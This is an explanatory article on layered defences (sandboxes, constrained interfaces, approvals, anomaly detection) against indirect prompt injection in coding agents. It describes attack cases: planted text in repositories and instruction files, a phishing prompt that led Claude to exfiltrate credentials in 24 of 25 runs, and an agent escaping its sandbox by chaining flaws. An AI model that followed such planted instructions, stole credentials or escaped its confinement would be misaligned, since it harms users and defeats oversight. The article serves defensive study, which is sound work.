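# Layered defence against indirect prompt injection in AI agents that run code

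## How text that an agent reads can become code that runs

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a large language model. The attacker plants instructions in material that the software will read, such as a web page, an email or a file, and the model follows them as though the user had given them. If the software is an AI agent with command-line access, the planted text can become code that runs on the user's computer.

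Practitioners ranked prompt injection first among the risks of language-model applications for the third year in a row in the August 2026 list from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation (Infosecurity Magazine, *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, 2026). As the article's title suggests, recorded incidents are still relatively few, so the ranking reflects concern more than recorded damage.

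### The agent's loop

An agent is a language model running in a loop. The model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing again. The software around the model is called the harness. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, uses "harness" to mean the layer that provides the tools and manages the model's input.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, tool descriptions, the user's request and a few facts about the working folder. It sends this to the model, which returns either a closing message to the user or a tool call, a structured request such as "run this command in this folder". The harness executes any tool call, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole text to the model again. This repeats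 until the model returns a message instead of a call. One request can lead to hundreds of calls, and each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so what the agent has read stays in the model's input until the harness has to condense a conversation that has grown too long.

Anthropic gives the example of asking Claude Code to fix failing tests. Claude Code might run the test suite, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. The model's context, which is all the text it is working from, then contains the user's one-line request as well as error messages and several files, none of which the user may have looked at.

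### Why instructions and data arrive together

The model receives its context as a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and produces, but developers can label the parts. In Codex, every item in the initial prompt has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in descending order of priority), which Bolin describes as an indication of how much weight the content should have. Even content given little weight can influence the model's output, and a file must have some influence for reading it to be useful.

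SQL injection is a similar problem in older software, and it has largely been solved. An attacker types a fragment of database language into a field on a web page, and the database runs it as a command. Parameterised queries prevent this by keeping the command and the value separate, so that the database engine cannot interpret the value as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no equivalent fix, because inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". Training a model to prefer its user's instructions, or marking outside text as data, adds a distinction that the underlying technology does not make. David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully mitigated and advises designers to reduce its likelihood and impact.

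A further difficulty is that users often want an agent to act on what it finds. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) describe an agent asked to summarise an issue (a bug report or request on a project's page). The agent finds that the issue depends on another one and summarises both. Text on a web page changed the task, but nobody would call that an attack. Tool documentation also changes an agent's behaviour, and needs to. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish a welcome adjustment from an injection by where the text came from and how far it shifted the task. Wording alone is not enough to tell them apart, because the same setup advice can be sound in a project's own manual and hostile in a stranger's comment.

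### Direct injection, indirect injection and malicious code

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types input meant to get round the model's restrictions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in text that the model retrieves while responding to someone else. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the concept of indirect injection in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing Chat and code-completion tools. They compared processing untrusted retrieved text to executing arbitrary code. This was mostly an analogy at the time, but agents with command-line access can now run commands that an attacker has placed in the text they read. Microsoft (2025) points out that even a plain text file can carry the attack.

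Indirect injection is also easy to confuse with an older danger, the malicious dependency. A dependency is a package of other people's code that a project relies on. If an attacker puts harmful code in one, it takes effect when somebody installs or runs the package, whether or not a language model is involved. Planted instructions, by contrast, have no effect until a model reads them and acts on them.

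Real attacks can mix them, for instance when planted text leads an agent to install a harmful package. A single incident could fall under three entries in OWASP's separate list of risks for agents: the hijacking of an agent's goal, compromised components in its supply chain and unexpected code execution, as TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises them.

### Remote code execution when running code is the job

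Remote code execution means that an outsider causes code of their choice to run on someone else's machine. "Remote" describes the attacker's location, not the route the attack takes. CIRCL (2025), Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, can therefore list a flaw in GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio under the title "Remote Code Execution" while describing an attacker who can "execute code locally". SANS Internet Storm Center's *Microsoft August 2025 Patch Tuesday* (2025) explains the same usage for a flaw in Microsoft Office, where the term applies even when the harmful code starts on the victim's own computer.

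The definition is enough for most software, because most software should not start arbitrary programs. In May, Microsoft (2026) described a hotel-finding agent that its researchers had built with Semantic Kernel, the company's open-source framework. The agent's search tool took a city name from the model and inserted it, unsanitised, into a line of code that the tool then evaluated. Injected text could reach that code through the model and launch a program on the machine. The model had worked as designed; the fault was in the tool, which trusted the model's output. The Semantic Kernel team has since fixed it. In a second report, in June, Microsoft (2026) described a chain of flaws in AutoGen Studio, an interface for building prototype agents, that began with untrusted web content and ended with code running on the agent's host.

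In a coding agent, text can become running code without such a flaw. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* describes these tools as executing arbitrary code by design, since an agent that develops software has to write code and run it to see what happens. They also commonly run with the same permissions as the user. Anthropic's documentation states that Claude Code can do anything the user can do from the command line. The running of unfamiliar code is therefore not, by itself, evidence of an attack.

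Whether an incident counts as remote code execution depends on who chose the code and whose privileges it ran with. If the model writes a faulty script that deletes the user's files, that is an accident, because no outsider chose the code. If the user downloads a project and asks the agent to run its tests, and the tests are malicious, an outsider's code runs with the user's privileges. That is remote code execution, but it involves no injection, because the model did what the user asked. If a planted comment leads the agent to run a command that the user never wanted, that is remote code execution through injection. Running the command inside a sealed container doesn't change this, but it does reduce the blast radius, meaning the most damage that a compromised agent could do with the access it has.

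"Chose" is best read a little loosely, so that an attacker who chooses the effect also counts as choosing the code. Greshake and colleagues observed that attackers might not need to script the details of an attack, since a model given only a goal may work out the steps. An attacker can then cause the model to produce a command that the attacker didn't write.

### The confused deputy

Security engineers named this pattern the "confused deputy" decades before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a nearly true story about a compiler, a program that translates source code into runnable form, at the timesharing company Tymshare. Engineers gave the compiler permission to write to a system folder, where it collected usage statistics. The compiler also let each user name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same folder. The user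 didn't have permission to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, so the billing information was lost.

Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, its own licence and its user's, when it could not specify which one it was using for a given request. He did not blame the code that wrote the debugging output, which had been correct when its programmers wrote it. His solution was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. With capabilities, the compiler would write debugging output only through a token that the user was able to provide.

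A coding agent is in the compiler's position, because it holds the user's authority over files, credentials and commands while taking in text from people who have no such authority. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) makes the same comparison. David C thinks the agent's case is worse than the compiler's, because engineers can repair a classical confused deputy, whereas a language model is "inherently confusable". The practical advice is to assess a system by the worst an attacker could do with direct access to its tools. David C also passes on a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The rule is simple, but it would often leave a coding agent unable to run commands, since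 much of what the agent reads comes from people who should not be able to run anything on the user's machine.

### Where planted text gets in

An attacker needs very little access. In *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) grade attackers by capability, and the weakest can only post a comment, an issue or a web page. Kashyap and colleagues likewise assume an attacker who controls neither the user's request nor the system prompt, and who need not know the task.

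Much of the exposure is in the repository, which holds a project's files and their history. Attackers can plant text in source-code comments, the README file that introduces the project, the manifest that lists its dependencies, or the record of past changes. On many public projects, strangers can also write issues and pull requests (proposed changes to the code). Outside the repository, an agent may read planted text in web pages, search results and published documentation. Instructions can also arrive in tool results, including replies from services that connect through the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for linking models to tools and data. Tool descriptions and file names can contain instructions too. Logs are a less obvious route, because a server's log may record strings that visitors sent, and an agent that opens the log to diagnose a fault will read them.

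Developers use agent instruction files, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, to record a project's conventions for the agent to follow. Claude Code adds the contents of CLAUDE.md to the context of every session. An attacker who can alter such a file does not need to disguise an instruction as data, because the harness already delivers the file's contents as guidance. NVIDIA warns that these files give adversaries a durable way to shape an agent's behaviour.

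### Four layers and two kinds of control

A steered model is one that is following planted instructions instead of the user's. Four layers can limit the harm it does:

- A sandbox is a boundary on the files, network and processes that the agent's own processes can reach, and something outside those processes enforces it.
- A constrained execution interface is a fixed set of operations through which the agent must ask for anything to run, with ordinary code checking each request.
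- Previewed approval is a decision to allow or refuse a specific action, which a person, or a second model acting as an approval classifier, takes after seeing the action and before it takes effect.
- Anomaly detection watches what the agent's processes do and flags departures from a rule, a usual pattern or the user's request.

Defences against injection do not all give the same kind of assurance. In its 2025 account, Microsoft calls a defence deterministic if a design choice guarantees that a particular attack will fail, even with a language model inside the system. A probabilistic defence makes an attack less likely to succeed but may not catch every instance. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the attacker could gain by rewording the injected text. A deterministic control, such as a rule that blocks connections to unlisted servers, treats the same request the same way, whatever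 text led to it. A model that judges whether a connection looks suspicious does not work this way, and neither does a person who has already approved many requests that day.

Christodorescu and colleagues illustrate the weakness of probabilistic controls with a monitor that correctly denies unauthorised access 99% of the time, which leaves 1% for an attacker to exploit. Attackers can search for the inputs that the monitor fails to block, rather than trying inputs at random.

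A deterministic check can still fail. Semantic Kernel had one before the vulnerable line of code, written as ordinary software with no model in it, but it let the researchers' attack through because its list of forbidden names had gaps. The fix relies largely on lists of what is permitted.

### Three rates

Published tests of these controls mostly report one of three figures. Two are attack success rates, which measure how often the attacker achieved the aim, either as a share of attack attempts or as a share of attack scenarios. These two rates can differ widely. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the attacker makes ten independent attempts in every scenario, at least one works in about 40% of scenarios (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The third figure, reported by Kashyap and colleagues among others, is the defence success rate, for which higher is better.

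The false positive rate is the share of harmless actions that a control blocks or flags, and the miss rate is the share of harmful actions that it lets through. Because harmful actions are rare, even a small false positive rate can overwhelm the people who read the alarms. If an agent performs 10,000 harmless actions and 10 harmful ones, a detector with a false positive rate of 1% and a miss rate of 10% raises 100 false alarms and 9 true ones. About eleven in twelve alarms are false, and one harmful action gets through.

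Unlike a miss rate, which measures a single control, an attack success rate usually measures the whole system. A low attack success rate may therefore be due as much to the model ignoring the planted text as to the control being tested.

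## Why the defence assumes that the model will sometimes be steered

The four layers are useful against injection mainly because models sometimes follow planted text. A model resists injection only with some probability, attackers can try again, and for some kinds of harm one success is enough. Anyone who gives an agent valuable access therefore needs a limit on the damage that still holds after the model has failed.

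The argument for layered defence depends on how often the model fails to resist an injection. A model that failed once in ten billion attempts would also resist "only with some probability", but few people would build four layers of defence around it.

### How often recent models fail

OpenAI reported in October 2026 that its GPT-6 Sol model scored 97.13% for robustness to indirect injection and 99.99% for direct injection, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). If the score is the share of attacks the model resisted, about 1 indirect attack in 35 succeeded.

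Anthropic's prompt injection results have been improving. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection evaluation it includes. It also says that in some circumstances Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions. In June, Anthropic had reported that Claude Mythos 5 achieved the best result yet on an injection benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. For coding work, Digital Applied (2026), citing the same June release, gives an attack success rate of 0.41%, down from 2.09% for Opus 4.8, with attackers making 200 attempts in each scenario.

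An attack success rate of 0.41% means that attacks sometimes succeed, but how often depends on whether the rate is a share of scenarios or of attempts. If it is a share of scenarios, an attacker with 200 tries succeeds in about one scenario in 240. If it is a share of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the same attacker has a 56% chance of succeeding at least once.

### What retries add

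Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 in Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and around 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker adjusts to what has already failed.

If the attempts were independent, the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts at 0.1% each would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. The observed figure is lower, but this does not mean that adapting was useless. One reason is that "roughly 0.1%" could be anything from 0.05% to 0.15%, which would put the probability between 4.9% and 13.9%.

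Scenarios also differ in difficulty. Suppose that attacks succeed 5% of the time in one scenario out of fifty and never in the other forty-nine. The average is still 0.1% per attempt, but after 100 attempts the attacker has succeeded in just under 2% of scenarios. Uneven difficulty therefore lowers the success rate over repeated attempts, while an attacker who learns from failure raises it. Anthropic's two numbers are not enough to separate these effects, but the failure rate rose from about one in a thousand to more than one in twenty once the attacker could keep trying.

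Real attackers do not always get 100 tries at one target. Someone who plants a comment on a project's page may have to wait days for an agent to read it, and failed attempts can leave traces. David C expects that attackers will usually have to refine an attack, and suggests watching for failed tool calls as an early sign of one. But attackers can also practise on any agent sold to the public, where the target won't see their failures.

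Attackers can also spread their attempts across many victims. If 1,000 agents read the same planted text and each has an independent 0.1% chance of following it, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. In practice the outcomes would not be independent. Many of the agents would run the same model, so the text might fail everywhere or work in many places at once.

A single successful attack matters more when the harm is hard to undo. A user with a backup can restore a deleted file, but an attacker can use a stolen password until someone notices the theft and changes it. The argument for assuming that the model will sometimes be steered is therefore strongest for agents that can reach credentials or private data, and weaker for an agent working on a disposable copy of public code.

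### Attacks on long command-line tasks

The *INFUSE* benchmark (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) tested 19 models on work close to what coding agents do. It contains 40 tasks, such as debugging a program or deploying a system, and 56 attack scenarios. The attackers' aims fell into five groups: stealing data, tampering with data, gaining extra privileges, disabling safeguards, and introducing compromised components. The researchers planted hostile text where the agent might come across it, including in file names, file contents, configuration files, command output and archives. The agent worked in an isolated container and could issue one command per turn.

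A language model then read the record of each run and judged whether the injection had influenced the agent's actions. Merely noticing or quoting the planted text did not count. Separate scripts checked for concrete evidence, such as a stolen file or a changed credential.

With no defence, the average attack success rate across models was 19.6% as measured by the judge and 15.4% as measured by the scripts. The judge's figure may be too low, because the judge tended to miss compromises that human reviewers recognised. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, 3.2%, but a spending cap cut its runs short, so Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the highest, 41.9%. Every model explicitly refused in 1% of runs or fewer.

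More capable models were not consistently safer. Attacks succeeded against GPT-5 in 26.3% of runs, three times the rate for the smaller GPT-5 Nano. GPT-5 often treated planted instructions as prerequisites for the user's task and carried them out alongside it. It completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, so checking for task completion would have been a poor way to detect attacks.

Nguyen and colleagues then tried several defences on five models, using 20 attacks and up to ten tasks on which agents were especially vulnerable.

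| Defence | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 58.2% |
| Instructions in the prompt warning against injection | 14.3% |
| Delimiters that label where each piece of text came from | 25.7% |
| Paraphrasing the input | 41.9% |
| Guard models (Qwen Guard and Llama Guard) | 43.8% and 44.0% |

Changing the wording of the prompt therefore protected the models better than adding a separate model to check for danger. Nguyen and colleagues describe the guard models as classifiers designed for chat that worked poorly on instructions hidden in files and command output. The comparison is slightly uneven, because the prompt-based defences were tested on only seven of the tasks for four of the five models. Paraphrasing made two of the models more vulnerable.

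The prompt wording also changed the share of tasks completed, lowering it by 16.9 percentage points for Gemma 3 12B and raising it by 42.4 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Even in the best average result, 14.3% of attacks succeeded, on a set that the researchers had chosen for its difficulty. That figure is not comparable with the 19.6% for the full benchmark, which includes many attacks that are easier to defend against.

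The harness also affects whether an attack succeeds. When the researchers replayed 456 previously successful attacks in Claude Code and Codex without changing the model, only 102 (22.4%) succeeded again. Some of that drop would probably occur in any repeat, because an attack that works only some of the time will sometimes fail on a second run. Still, the INFUSE rates are not estimates of how often the commercial products fail.

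### When the rate approaches zero

Improvement in the best models is a serious objection to this assumption. The attack success rate in Anthropic's coding tests fell about fivefold between Opus 4.8 and the June release. In February, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, according to VentureBeat's report on its system card. If models keep improving, the other layers will interrupt work and limit what the agent can do in order to guard against attacks that almost never succeed.

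However, a score of zero is weaker evidence than it seems. If the test consisted of 200 independent attempts, a model that failed 1.5% of the time would score zero about one time in twenty. Opus 4.8, a later model than Opus 4.6, had a rate of 2.09% in the coding test that Digital Applied describes. The higher rate is probably due to a harder test rather than a weaker model, in which case the earlier zero was partly due to an easier test.

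Results from one setting also do not carry over to another. VentureBeat's figures for Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface with extended reasoning differ greatly from its coding result. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, it was still 57.1% by the 200th attempt. A coding agent that also operates a browser is exposed in both settings.

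Fixed sets of attacks are also limited because developers can improve a model against the kinds of attack in the set, while a real attacker can invent others. Public competitions come closer to real conditions. In one, reported by Dziemian and colleagues in 2026 and cited by Nguyen and colleagues, people attacked 13 models across 41 realistic scenarios. More than 8,000 attacks succeeded, with at least one against every model, including leading systems with their deployed defences.

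Also, not everyone uses the best model. Many of the models in INFUSE are small or old, and people choose such models because they are cheap or can run on their own machines. A harness that lets its user switch models cannot rely on any one model's resistance to injection, but a block on unlisted network destinations works the same way with all of them.

Growing access also offsets some of the improvement. Anthropic says that safeguards and training have steadily reduced the likelihood that a deployed agent fails, while the damage a failure could do keeps growing. By May 2026, Anthropic routinely gave Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. If the chance of failure falls tenfold while the possible damage rises tenfold, the expected loss stays the same.

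### When there is nothing suspicious to notice

The objection also assumes that a good enough model could recognise every attack. An internal exercise that Anthropic ran in February 2026 casts doubt on this. A researcher sent an employee a phishing email that looked like a colleague's ordinary request to run something, with a prompt ready to paste into Claude Code. The prompt read like routine task instructions, but its setup steps included reading the employee's cloud credentials, encoding them and sending them to an outside address. The employee launched Claude Code with the prompt. When Anthropic ran the same prompt 25 times, Claude completed the theft 24 times.

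This was direct prompt injection, because the instructions reached the model through the user, so the result does not measure how Claude handles hostile text in a file or web page. All 25 runs also used the same prompt, so 24 out of 25 is not a general success rate for phishing.

Anthropic explains that the model's defences did not help in this case because they rely on what the user intends, and the user had entered the instructions, so a classifier had nothing anomalous to detect. Anthropic believes a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. Only limits outside the model would have worked: a control on outgoing connections that blocked the transfer whatever its purpose, and a file boundary that kept the credentials out of reach.

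An injected instruction can be hard to distinguish from the user's task. A developer who asks an agent to follow a project's setup guide has asked it to obey text that someone else wrote. If an attacker has added a step to the guide, the agent encounters that step while doing what the user requested. The agent could still reject a step that sends credentials somewhere, because setting up a project should not involve that. The attack is harder to recognise when the added step resembles something that setup guides often require, such as downloading a package.

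The exercise also nearly became an accidental indirect attack. Anthropic staff shared the working prompt on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, to discuss it. Someone then pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. The team added a distinctive marker to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked up the text.

### Whether injection can be cured

David C, technical director for platforms research at the National Cyber Security Centre, doubts that prompt injection will ever be fully mitigated. He therefore tells organisations that no product or appliance will remove the risk completely, and advises them to beware of any supplier that claims to "stop" it. He is particularly wary of filters that look for known hostile phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. He wants designers to rely more on deterministic safeguards that limit what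 the system can do than on keeping malicious text away from the model.

His article is a signed blog post, and he predicts only "a good chance" that no proper fix will come. Nobody can currently guarantee resistance because models do not separate instructions from data, but this does not imply a minimum failure rate, and the rate could in principle keep falling.

Model developers take a similar position. Anthropic states that "protection in the model layer will never be 100% effective" and concludes that it cannot stand alone. According to the security vendor Penligent's summary of OpenAI's March 2026 guidance, OpenAI observes that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering (the manipulation of people) more than crude commands to ignore previous instructions. OpenAI therefore asks designers to build systems that limit the effects of a successful manipulation,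 rather than to identify every malicious input.

Both companies have a commercial reason to present their models as safe, which makes the admission more credible. The admission also shifts some responsibility to whoever builds and configures the rest of the system.

David C worries that builders will take up that responsibility late. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites already relied on databases and few had dealt with the problem. Defaults improved after a decade of breaches. He fears the same will happen with language models as companies build them into most of their applications. He suggests that if a system's security cannot tolerate the risk that remains after the four layers, it may be a poor use for a language model.

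## The sandbox: limits on files and processes

When a steered model runs a command, the command is an ordinary process, and the operating system can restrict it like any other. A limit is a sandbox if something outside the agent's own processes enforces it, usually the kernel (the core of the operating system) or a hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines).

System prompts and permission lists can look like sandboxes but don't meet this definition. A system prompt can include an instruction to stay inside the project folder, but this works only if the model follows it, and a model steered by an injection follows the attacker's instructions instead. Zed, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, notes that modern models follow such system prompt instructions fairly well, but that the instructions do very little against injection. A permission list inside the harness is stronger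 because ordinary code checks each request against it. However, the harness checks only the request and can't control the command once it is running.

Containers are harder to classify. A container bundles a program with the files it needs and gives it its own view of the file system. Many teams use containers only for packaging, so that software runs the same way on every machine. Such a container may be able to write to the user's home folder, or to the channel through which programs control Docker, the most common container system. Anthropic warns that access to that channel effectively gives access to the whole host machine. It advises anyone relying on a container to check what the container can write to, which credentials it can reach and where it can connect.

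### Why the harness loses sight of a command

Suppose an agent asks to run a project's tests, and the harness checks the request against its rules and allows it. The test runner then starts a compiler, a few scripts and perhaps a package manager, and each of these can start more programs. The harness doesn't check any of them. NVIDIA explains that an application can inspect a tool call before it runs but cannot see into a subprocess, and that attackers often use an approved tool to reach a restricted one.

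Adding more rules doesn't solve this. Zed let users block commands by pattern before it had a sandbox. It now regards those patterns as guidelines for a well-behaved agent, because the same action can be written in too many ways to block them all. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a Linux sandbox that can inspect the arguments of each command. The sandbox uses this inspection as a signal for tightening other limits but doesn't rely on it as a boundary, since hostile code can rename or reimplement a tool.

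An operating-system limit applies later, when a process tries to open a file or a network connection. The process can do this only through a system call to the kernel, which applies the sandbox's rules whatever program made the call. Child processes inherit the rules. OpenAI's *Sandbox* documentation for Codex lists git, package managers and test runners among the programs that run under the same restrictions as the command that started them. The control is therefore deterministic. An attacker who rewords the planted text may change which commands the model runs, but not which files those commands can open.

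The kernel can't distinguish an edit the user wanted from one an attacker wanted if both are to files in the permitted folder.

### What each form shares with the host

Sandboxes differ in how much of the host computer they share with the code inside them. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) groups them by where the boundary lies: in a kernel shared with the host, in the runtime of a particular programming language, or around a separate kernel. Coding agents mostly use shared or separate kernels because they need to run programs in many languages.

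The lightest sandboxes are Seatbelt, which is built into macOS, and bubblewrap, a Linux tool. They run a command directly on the user's system, with the user's own programs, under a policy that limits what the command can touch. Containers supply their own files but still use the host's kernel, so one flaw in that kernel can let code escape, as *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) points out. gVisor puts a second kernel between the container and the host's kernel. This second kernel runs as an ordinary program and handles the container's system calls, which exposes less of the host's kernel but slows down software that makes many such calls. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and code inside it would have to break through the hypervisor to reach the host. MicroVMs, such as those Firecracker runs, are virtual machines reduced to a few essential parts so they start quickly.

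| Form | Kernel | Files | Approximate start-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubblewrap | Host's | Host's, limited by policy | 30 ms |
| Docker container | Host's | Its own, plus any shared folders | 300 ms |
| gVisor | Its own, running as a program on the host's | Its own, plus any shared folders | 200 ms |
| Firecracker microVM | Its own | Its own, plus any shared folders | 100 ms |

The times come from Wang and Zheng, who benchmarked only Docker and their own Sandlock (about 6 ms), so the others are rough.

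The table is not quite a ranking by strength. Prasakis accepts that containers isolate less well than microVMs but considers the comparison with Seatbelt unsettled, because Seatbelt shares the kernel but also enforces a policy in it. Configuration also matters, since a tight policy over a shared kernel may restrict an attacker more than a virtual machine that can write to the user's entire home folder.

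The risk from a shared kernel also depends on the attacker. Someone who plants a comment in a project would need both a working kernel exploit and a model that will run it. There are often easier routes, which the file rules below are meant to close. NVIDIA recommends a separate kernel but does not require one. Wang and Zheng leave kernel flaws out of their threat model for a developer's own machine, but prefer a microVM when mutually hostile customers share hardware. *Tracekit Box* (2026) gives every agent job its own Firecracker microVM, on the grounds that this is the strongest isolation that still starts fast enough. Any sandbox can have flaws that let code out, and Prasakis cites an incident in which an OpenAI agent escaped by finding and exploiting a chain of them.

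### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic uses a different form of isolation in each of its three main agent products. In claude.ai, the chat service, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, and the container's files last for one session. No code runs on the user's machine, so the sandbox is there to protect Anthropic's infrastructure and keep customers apart. The drawback is that Claude has no lasting workspace and can't reach the user's files.

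Claude Code needs those files. At launch, Claude could read freely but needed approval to write, run a command or use the network. Anthropic later added a sandbox based on Seatbelt and bubblewrap, which allows writes inside the workspace and blocks network access by default. The harness runs outside this sandbox and decides whether to apply it to each command. If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may ask to run it again outside. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injection or a tired user's click could therefore get a command run without the sandbox. Users and administrators can turn off these retries.

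Claude Cowork is for office work, and Anthropic doesn't expect its users to judge whether a shell command is safe. Cowork therefore runs code in a full virtual machine that can access only two folders on the host: the one the user selected and a settings folder. Users can share a folder as read-only, writable, or writable without deletion. The software has to resolve symbolic links (files that point to other locations) before it checks a path, because a link inside a permitted folder can point outside it.

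In the first version of Cowork, the agent's loop also ran inside the virtual machine. This gave a strong guarantee that no outside component had the authority to grant an exception, but it also meant that the whole product stopped working if the machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the loop out and left code execution inside. It considers the loss of security minimal because the virtual machine still confines whatever code the agent runs. That seems right for the code, but a process outside the virtual machine now acts on the model's output, and the old guarantee depends on how carefully Anthropic wrote that process.

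Across the three products, Anthropic found that gVisor, the hypervisor and the system-call filters were dependable, and that the faults were in the code it had written around them.

When OpenAI's Codex runs locally, its sandbox resembles Claude Code's, using Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap plus a system-call filter on Linux. However, Codex turns its sandbox on in the default permissions mode, whereas Claude Code's is off until somebody enables it. OpenAI also says the Codex sandbox covers built-in file operations as well as the commands Codex starts, while Claude Code's file tools follow permission rules instead.

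Codex has three sandbox modes: read-only, write access to the workspace, and full access with no sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex recommends workspace access for folders under version control, where the user can recover earlier versions of a file, and read-only for other folders. In the cloud version, a setup phase can use the network to install dependencies, and the agent then works offline by default. In its own deployment, OpenAI permits only the read-only and workspace modes.

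### What each file rule prevents

NVIDIA treats a ban on writing outside the workspace as mandatory because some files outside it run automatically. A shell, for example, executes a start-up file whenever the user opens a terminal. If a sandboxed command can edit that file, the attacker's code will run later, outside the sandbox and with the user's full privileges. Replacing a common program in the user's folders would have the same result. NVIDIA wants organisations to block writes to the most sensitive paths even when the user approves the change.

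Some files inside the workspace are just as dangerous. Some define hooks, which are commands that the harness or another tool runs automatically on events such as a code commit or a new prompt. Others contain the command that launches a local tool server, a program on the user's machine that offers extra tools to the agent. An agent that could edit these files could make code run outside its sandbox. If the files are part of the repository, the change could also reach everyone who clones it.

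Vendors deal with this by making parts of the writable folder read-only, but they don't agree on which parts:

- Codex protects the folders that hold git's data and Codex's own configuration.
- Zed protects git's folder and doesn't let the agent ask for an exception.
- Claude Code has a longer list, which includes its settings, hooks, skills and tool-server file, as well as shell start-up files and editor settings.
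- Cursor, another code editor, protects editor settings, git hooks and most of its own folder, but leaves the subfolders for rules, commands, skills and agents writable. Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland, in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, print the policy.

Instruction files such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md are a borderline case. They contain prose and don't run, but a steered model that edits one can leave instructions for later sessions. NVIDIA says that only the user should change them. Anthropic's and OpenAI's documented lists of protected project paths include neither file. One likely reason is that developers often want the agent to keep these files up to date.

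Limits on reading are usually looser. By default, a sandboxed command in Claude Code can read almost the entire computer, including files that hold credentials, although a setting can block reads outside the working folders. NVIDIA recommends such a block but does not treat it as mandatory. Many tools need to read something outside the workspace, such as the shell's configuration, and NVIDIA suggests allowing this only while the sandbox starts up. Reading does the most harm when the data can also leave the machine. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, the article that announced Claude Code's sandbox, argues that a sandbox needs both file and network limits. Without network limits, a compromised agent can send out the files it reads, and without file limits it can alter the system to gain network access.

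### Clearing what an attacker leaves behind

A sandbox that runs for weeks collects downloaded packages, generated scripts, cached credentials and code from earlier projects. An attacker who gets in can use all of it. NVIDIA suggests either creating a new environment for each task or rebuilding a long-lived one regularly, for example every week. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* recommends one sandbox per session, because a sandbox that persists across users can carry contamination from one user to the next.

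Discarding an environment clears only what was inside it. The project folder is on the host, so it survives, as do CLAUDE.md files, the product's memory of earlier conversations and the saved state of long-running agents. An injection that reaches any of these is loaded again each time the agent starts. Anthropic expects that checking this material with classifiers at the start of a session will have to become more common. Such a check would be probabilistic, so it could miss an injection that deleting the files would remove.

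Prasakis surveyed people about sandboxes before building SideKernel, a microVM sandbox for Macs, and several asked for set-ups they could save and reuse. SideKernel creates a new virtual machine at every launch, but a command saves installed packages and settings for later machines. A harmful package would carry over along with the useful ones. Users could avoid much of this risk by saving the environment before the agent reads anything from outside.

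### Hooks and tool servers outside the boundary

Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the processes they start. Hooks, local tool servers and various helper programs run outside it with the user's full access. NVIDIA finds that many agent products likewise apply the sandbox only when the model calls a command-line tool.

Anthropic first ran Cowork's local tool servers inside the virtual machine but later moved them out, because they were hard to audit there, updates to the machine had broken their dependencies, and some of them had to talk to databases or other programs on the host. Anthropic now treats them like any other software that a user chooses to install and lets administrators decide which ones to allow. But the agent can still call these servers. If a server can delete records in a database, a steered model may be able to delete them too, however well the virtual machine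 confines its code.

Hooks can also run too early. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws in Claude Code that let a repository's code run before the user had agreed to trust the folder. In the simplest case, Claude Code read the project's settings at start-up and ran a hook it found there. An attacker did not need to steer the model, and a sandbox around the model's commands would not have helped. Anthropic fixed this by not reading project settings until the user accepts the trust prompt.

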